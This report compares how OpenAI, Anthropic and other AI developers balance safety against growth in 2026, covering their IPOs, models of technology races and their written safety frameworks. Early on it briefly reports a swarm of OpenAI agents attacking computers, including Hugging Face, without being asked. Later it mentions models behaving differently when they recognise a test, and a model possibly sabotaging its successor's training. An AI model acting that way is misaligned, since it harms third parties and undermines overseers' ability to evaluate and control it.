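# How leading AI developers differ on safety, growth and public listing

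## The companies, the terms and the events of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Leaders at both have warned that this technology could end in catastrophe, and both companies make money by making it more powerful and selling it. In June 2026 they filed their first papers for a stock market listing, a week apart. By autumn their plans had diverged. Anthropic listed in November, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a listing "ill-advised" for the time being and postponed OpenAI's until 2027 at the earliest, as Randall reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026).

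### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a command to a computer. Training starts with random parameters. In the long first stage, called pretraining, the developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of words. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for giving helpful answers and finishing tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. The developer earns money from the finished model through subscriptions and usage fees. Customers increasingly use the model as an agent, which means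 it works through a task of many steps with little supervision.

Capability is what a model can do, whether useful or dangerous. Many skills are both, since engineers can use a model that finds software flaws to fix them, and attackers can use it to break in. Alignment is getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. Poor alignment is feared mainly in strong models, because in a weak one it is only a nuisance. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the economic damage was minimal, but that a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic harm.

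Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, study and run its models, and much of the money goes there. A rule of thumb in the field puts the work of pretraining at about six arithmetical operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take, as round figures for illustration, a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

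One AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7,000 years to complete this run. With 25,000 such chips, the run takes about fifteen weeks and costs about $125 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

Even that is a small part of the total cost. Developers also need chips for smaller experiments beforehand, failed runs, the later stages of training, and answering customers' questions. In the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments covering 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to figures from The Information that Randall cited. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Charities and universities do not spend on this scale, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier needs paying customers or investors, and usually both.

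Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. People use the phrase for both partial and full automation of that work. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry, referring to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The protesters outside Anthropic's offices in November wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful ones autonomously, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). A company can report partial automation and oppose full automation without contradicting itself.

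### Where growth and safety compete, and where they do not

Safety work needs the same chips and researchers as growth. Chips used to test a model for deception or monitor agents are unavailable for training the next model or serving customers. Many people who can do alignment research could do capability research instead, and companies do move them between the two. A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's shifting a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

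On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The delay was at least six weeks, which would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its rivals. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

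In other respects, growth helps safety, because researchers need capable models to study. Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compared learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair argument for giving researchers strong models, but it does not by itself show that anyone needs to build models stronger than those that already exist. Amodei now thinks researchers have plenty to learn from existing models.

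Alignment can also make a product better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, described a method for training a model on people's choices between two behaviours, as a way to convey wishes that are hard to write as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. The method made models better behaved, but it also set off the commercial race.

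Anthropic's founders built their company on the hope that competition could improve safety. They wanted a race to the top, in which developers match each other's safety practices, rather than a race to the bottom, in which developers cut safety to keep up with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described one way this could work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His only evidence is his own recollection, and he names no case. He also concedes that the main difficulty is that Anthropic influences rivals most when it leads, but a leading company speeds up the whole field.

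### How OpenAI and Anthropic began

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make a financial return. Donations did not cover the cost of the compute that the research came to require. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. In 2025 it turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, which now sells ChatGPT and is still controlled by the nonprofit.

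Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and felt they did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Dario Amodei says the group left because it believed that a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and argued for sensible rules could change the industry, lowering the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

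OpenAI's December 2020 announcement of the departures was friendlier and vaguer. OpenAI wrote that the people leaving were planning a new project, which would probably involve less product development and more research, and that it supported the move. That forecast held only until 2023, when Anthropic released Claude. The accounts can all be true, but each comes from people with a stake in the dispute, and the harshest comes from unnamed former employees speaking more than five years after the departures.

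Anthropic stated its purpose in its founding documents, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) compared the successive versions. In 2021 the company committed to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings presuppose that the company will build advanced AI.

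### The other developers

Google DeepMind is Google's AI division and makes the Gemini models. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it can draw on the profits of a search and advertising business. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became important in AI by giving away the parameters, or weights, of its Llama models. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 after breaking with OpenAI. In 2026 xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which was due to go public on 12 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia in signing a White House accord on AI safety in September, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

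The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, the online retailer Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu with GLM. They release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. This makes the models cheap to adopt and easy to study, but the developer cannot withdraw a model later or see what people do with it. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He was explaining how much a six-week delay matters, so he had some reason to stress how small the lead is, though he is also well placed to know.

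### Public benefit corporations, IPOs and prospectuses

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things to balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors to weigh all three but does not set how much weight each receives. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, as its full name in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) shows, so the legal form alone cannot explain any difference between the two companies. There is also little precedent, because few such companies trade on a stock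 exchange and those that do are far smaller than Anthropic, as Huamani noted in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. It raises money and brings in shareholders who may press for profits. The company must also publish regular accounts, which outsiders otherwise see only through leaks. American companies may first file confidentially, which lets the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, review their finances before investors see them. Filing does not commit a company to going public. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing, it said only that it now had the option of going public after the review.

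Before an IPO, an American company files a public prospectus on Form S-1 that sets out its accounts, risks and governance. The law makes a company liable for leaving out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, and a long list is poor evidence of how much weight the directors give to any one of them. Huamani counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), still thought that the company had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly.

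### The events of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic acted similarly in early June. Stan pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) that within two weeks both had published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models to date and filed for IPOs. Most of their current public differences emerged in the months that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
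| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO | Anthropic |
| 8 June | OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO | SiliconANGLE |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Amodei |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigns from Anthropic and accuses both of "gambling with our lives" | Randall |
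| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace of capability growth; Altman agrees on pacing and rules out an IPO in 2026 | Randall |
| 29 September | Six American companies sign the White House accord | Basu |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly | Anthropic |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange | Huamani |
| 30 November | Amodei discloses the delay in training Anthropic's next model | Lotz |

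### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can directly observe how safe a developer is, so any comparison has to rest on indirect evidence. Economists and other theorists have modeled technology races to show when competitors cut safety, but the results depend on the conditions they choose, and a different choice can reverse them. Safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, are specific enough to check, but each company can change its own. Charters and share classes determine who could overrule the managers, but not whether anyone would. Audited accounts probably provide the most reliable figures available, but they need not show safety spending separately, and one experiment can serve both safety and growth.

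Actions that require a company to give something up deserve more weight than its statements. The two that stand out in 2026 are OpenAI's postponement of its listing and Anthropic's postponement of a training run, though each company may have had other motives. The Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI had already said in June that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company.

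Outside raters depend heavily on what developers publish, so they partly reward disclosure. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee, can see far more, but on terms the developer has agreed to. Staff know the most, but the few who speak publicly are not a random sample, and many of them own shares. Tests measure a model's behaviour directly, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Incident counts reflect candour as well as safety, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse. Laws and accords are easy to compare by their wording, but not by how well companies comply with them. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and according to Basu, the one-page document leaves the companies to police themselves.

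## What models of a technology race predict

Race models are simple mathematical models in which companies or countries compete to be the first to reach a dangerous technology. Researchers use them to work out when a competitor that would rather be careful cuts back on safety anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model that later researchers still build on.

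### How a lead pays for safety

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

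A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters. Dropping precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so it seldom changes who wins when µ is high and teams differ widely in ability.

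Suppose team A has capability 0.7, team B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, and both teams know these numbers. If A keeps its safety at 0.5, its score is 0.2. B can beat that score by setting its own safety just under 0.3. B then wins and its AI works about three times in ten, so this choice is worth about 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to B, so B undercuts A's safety and A loses the race.

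A therefore has to lower its safety until undercutting no longer pays. If A's safety is s, B gets s − 0.2 by undercutting and 0.5s by letting A win. The two are equal at s = 0.4, so A settles at 40% safety, wins, and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The general rule, with Δ for the leader's advantage in capability, is:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 0.1 would have let A reach 20% safety, and a lead of 0.5 would have let it reach complete safety. If enmity had been 1, the original lead of 0.2 would have let A reach only 20%. A's wish to be careful hardly affects the result, because B's threat to undercut A limits how safe A can be.

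### More rivals, more hostility, more information

The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all the capabilities that the teams might have. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases.

| Teams | µ | e | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
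| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When all capabilities are known, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. With µ at 1, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. More hostility between teams never lowers the risk.

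Unexpectedly, risk in the model is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Teams that know each other's capabilities can tell when the race is close, and the leader in a close race can take few safety precautions without losing its lead. This result suggests that developers should not be made to reveal their progress to one another, but it assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it later.

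### Rivals that can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that observe each other and can change how fast they develop their technology at any time. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises the further the firm goes above the threshold.

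Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends largely on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the hazard of racing is below 0.5 on the paper's scale, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above 1, they can sustain a safe pace but not all-out racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race, even though two evenly matched firms would both earn more if both paced themselves.

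Information has the opposite effect here. If a firm can hide a new model until deployment, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. Companies that release models every few months and study each other's releases look more like these firms than like teams making a single choice, so I would not base a case against transparency on the 2013 result. But transparency only makes restraint possible, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this part of the model however short the delay.

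*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models why companies might race even when they expect to be worse off for it. In the model, firms divide resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When there are enough firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, but so could a sincere belief that the risk is worth taking. Their public behaviour would look the same in both cases.

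In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three racing labs using figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that racing labs would choose that speed. A common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe to about 4%. Because the 75% is an assumption, the calculation shows only how much a common rule could achieve if the race is that dangerous.

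In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute while the race continues lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Most of the benefit in the model comes from having more time to learn before each new level of capability.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Progress on safety can also change how much risk competitors choose to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rival states, models two players whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a player can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better.

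In one example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a player deploys it. If the strongest version carries a risk above about 20%, both players can hold back while one is ahead, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version they have. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes each use of the strongest version safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Further improvements lower the total risk, because both players are already deploying the strongest version they have. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high.

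The same could happen if a company refuses to release a model without reliable monitoring, then releases it once it has a monitor that works fairly well. This isn't a reason to avoid safety research, but a new safeguard should come with a check on what the developer does with the extra confidence.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race is sometimes less dangerous than an uneven one. When enmity is high, a competitor that is behind but could still win by cutting corners may take more risk than it would if it caught up. A competitor with no real chance of winning tends to give up.

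An experiment with people offers some support for this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised their own chance of a setback. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and after their opponent had chosen it.

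The researchers set out to test whether the level of risk and people's attitudes to risk predicted unsafe choices, and found no evidence that either did. They found the results about falling behind by looking through the data afterwards, so those results need repeating. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm bystanders and competitors too.

### Customers, courts and reputation

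Drug companies also race to market, mostly without a collapse in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to pressures that make a company bear more of the cost of the harm it does. Customers pay less for products they think are unsafe, courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and a bad reputation reduces future sales.

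The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may misjudge it. Many victims of an AI failure would never have bought the product. Courts cannot collect more than a company can pay, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. If capabilities jump suddenly, complaints and lawsuits may come too late to matter.

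They describe safety as a choice between cooperating with a rival and taking advantage of it. Take, for illustration, a company that earns 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 3 if it alone cuts corners, 1 if both do, and 0 if it alone is careful. With p as the probability that the rival is careful, being careful pays when:

4p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2

If fines lower the reward for cutting corners alone from 3 to 2, the company needs only a one-in-three chance that its rival will be careful to make being careful worthwhile. If that reward were 5, the company would do better by cutting corners even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. Rules can therefore help by changing the rewards, without prescribing exactly how safe a product must be. Openness can also help, because it gives rivals reason to trust each other. Antitrust law limits what the companies may agree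 among themselves.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model some of these pressures in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two companies share a market, test their products, pay for part of any harm, and can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. They still release too early when the first to market keeps a larger share of it. When testing reveals little, they can instead release too late, because each waits for the other to go first and discover the dangers. The model applies much better to an ordinary chatbot, which its developer can switch off, than to a system released with open weights.

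### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped for a race to the top, which would add a reward for safety to this competition. Some recruits choose an employer for its responsible practices, and Amodei says that customers and the press also sometimes push rivals to copy a practice. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that a company publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk can improve society's oversight. Amodei rejects the idea that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he accepts that commercial pressure also pushes companies to weaken safety.

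The argument makes sense within the race models. If a practice attracts better researchers, it raises a company's capability as well as its safety, so it sets the company back less than it seems to. But this works only for practices that outsiders can see and that bring in enough recruits or customers to outweigh the disadvantages. Publishing a risk report probably qualifies. Leaving a finished model unreleased for six months is visible but puts the company at a large disadvantage, and careful work that outsiders don't see attracts no recruits or customers. A race to the top could therefore make the whole industry more open without slowing it down.

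Recruitment could also work against the aim, because if the researchers who care most about safety all join one company, its rivals lose the employees most likely to object from within. The mechanism works only if some candidates care enough about safety to choose an employer by it, and the other companies still badly want to hire them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Anthropic set the terms. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also doubts that outside monitoring works unless the government compels it, noting that banks have supervisors in their offices only because the state requires it. On this view, rivals might copy a practice faithfully and gain little safety from it.

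The models differ on how much one company's restraint can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm commits to moving more cautiously and its competitors believe it, they slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding everyone. Either way, a promise that a company can drop at will is a weak commitment.

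Amodei concedes that leading the field conflicts with not speeding it up, though he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. This conflict barely exists in the 2013 model, where only the gap between teams matters, so a careful company should get as far ahead as it can. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the leader's progress has outpaced safety, so a company that takes the lead by racing endangers everyone. Amodei's call for a slower pace fits their model better. He thinks Anthropic's record validates its strategy overall, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

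### How well the assumptions fit today's market

The 2013 model assumes a single winner, but several companies now sell comparable AI systems. Askell and colleagues allowed for a race to stay ahead that never ends, and noted that latecomers can benefit from the leader's research, which makes speed less valuable. Choi and colleagues list several reasons an early lead could last, including data from users that improves the product, customers who find it hard to switch, and internal models that help build the next ones. If this last effect, called recursive self-improvement, proves strong, the assumption of one winner will look more realistic than it does now. Incentives depend on what executives expect, so the belief that someone will win may be enough to make them race.

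The model's least realistic assumption is that every gain in safety sets a team back by the same amount. Some alignment work, such as training on people's preferences, also makes an AI system easier to sell, while delaying a release can reduce sales and shrink a company's lead. The assumption therefore fits decisions about speed much better than it fits alignment research. The model also assumes that teams know how safe their projects are, but a real company can be overconfident and cut safety without meaning to.

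The 2013 model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Developers now face all three, but the conflict between speed and caution remains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may still lose ground to faster rivals, and there is little evidence on how well the industry's common voluntary measures work in the long run. Gan applied his model to the September White House accord and found that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

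### What would tell the two pictures apart

If the race to the bottom is real, we should see developers shorten their testing or loosen a safeguard after a rival gains on them, and see other developers follow. The 2013 model also implies that a company will be more careful when it has a comfortable lead than when it is level with a rival. If Stafford and colleagues are right about desperate laggards, the worst lapses in a hostile race should come from strong companies that have fallen behind.

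In a race to the top, by contrast, one developer would adopt a practice that puts it at some disadvantage, and its rivals would follow some months later, with no new law to explain the change. They would also keep the practice when competition intensified. Records of why candidates turned down job offers, or why customers switched supplier, would help show that the rewards Amodei describes were the cause. Without such records, similar responses to a shared shock are easy to mistake for imitation. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, for instance, every developer had its own reasons to tighten control of its agents.

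A race to the top and a race to the bottom can also happen at once, in different practices. Companies might publish longer risk reports every year while spending fewer weeks testing each model. Anthropic's six-week training delay does not fit the simplest model of a race to the bottom, but it would be part of a race to the top only if its rivals followed.

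## Written safety policies compared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR later counted twelve companies with a framework. Developers used these frameworks to set out when they would stop developing or deploying a model, before they came under pressure to continue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since rewritten those passages.

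### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains four capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would normally have to recruit to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. There may be only a few hundred such specialists.

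Another threshold concerns sabotage by misaligned AI. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly act in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successor. The remaining threshold covers AI that automates research, especially AI research.

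For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low. The two lists differ widely on novel weapons. Anthropic promises to extend its existing filters, access controls and security to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detection. Under the industry list, developers would need a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably trick the model or steal its weights. That would probably take security at about level 4 of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Level 4 is enough to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, but Anthropic does not promise it for itself.

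Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors.

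The threshold for automated research has a numerical part. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. "Double" here refers to progress and not to researchers' output. If an ordinary year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, it brings a ninefold gain, and a year at double the rate must match two ordinary years:

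9 × 9 = 81

In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On the illustrative baseline above, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

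The policy does not automatically stop anything at that point. Anthropic's own list of measures for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for trouble, systematic alignment tests, and attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic had already met the last of these goals in October, after comparing an automated attacker with bounty hunters on its biological weapons filters. The policy also requires an outside review of the Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

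### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is Version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It aims to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

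Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

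OpenAI sets its highest threshold for AI research, called Critical, much higher than Anthropic sets its own. A model reaches Critical if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The measures are not identical, but a company whose rate of progress had doubled would have met Anthropic's threshold and could still be well short of Critical. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, when its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

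OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The new framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI published the new document in May, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

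### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. In version 3.0, of September 2025, these covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 combines the last two. When a model reaches a level, Google protects its weights against theft and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the update's stronger security standard but found the new governance section thin and the whole scheme dependent on Google's own judgement.

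Meta replaced its policy on 8 April 2026, as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The new policy, version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control. Under the previous framework, version 1.1, Meta would stop developing a model if it uniquely enabled one of the listed catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made this condition narrow, because Meta's model would not meet it if a rival's model had the same ability.

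xAI organised its policy of 31 December 2025 around malicious use and loss of control, as xAI (2025) set out. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts a model's behaviour into its potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with both good and bad uses. xAI has been readier than the others to set numbers. In an August 2025 version it said a model should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the model can check such figures, but the second is a very low standard.

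The table compares the three longer policies. Google's entries on safeguards follow the procedure it set out in version 3.0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Dangers tracked | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research |
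| What crosses a threshold | A described ability, or a doubled rate of AI progress | High: easier routes to severe harm. Critical: new routes | An ability that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
| During training | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Safeguards at Critical | Security for the weights |
| Before or during internal use | Public analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in use poses significantly greater risks | Security controls at High, further safeguards at Critical | Safety case for large-scale use of models that speed up AI research |
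| At release | Public analysis of any significantly more capable model | Adequate safeguards from High upwards | Approved safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on staff advice; the board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can relax the duty | Board, after consulting the Trust, by changing the policy | Leadership, if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Google, by its own judgement |

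### If a rival goes ahead

In the race models, a careful company cuts back on safety because a less careful one threatens to overtake it. All three companies' written policies address this situation.

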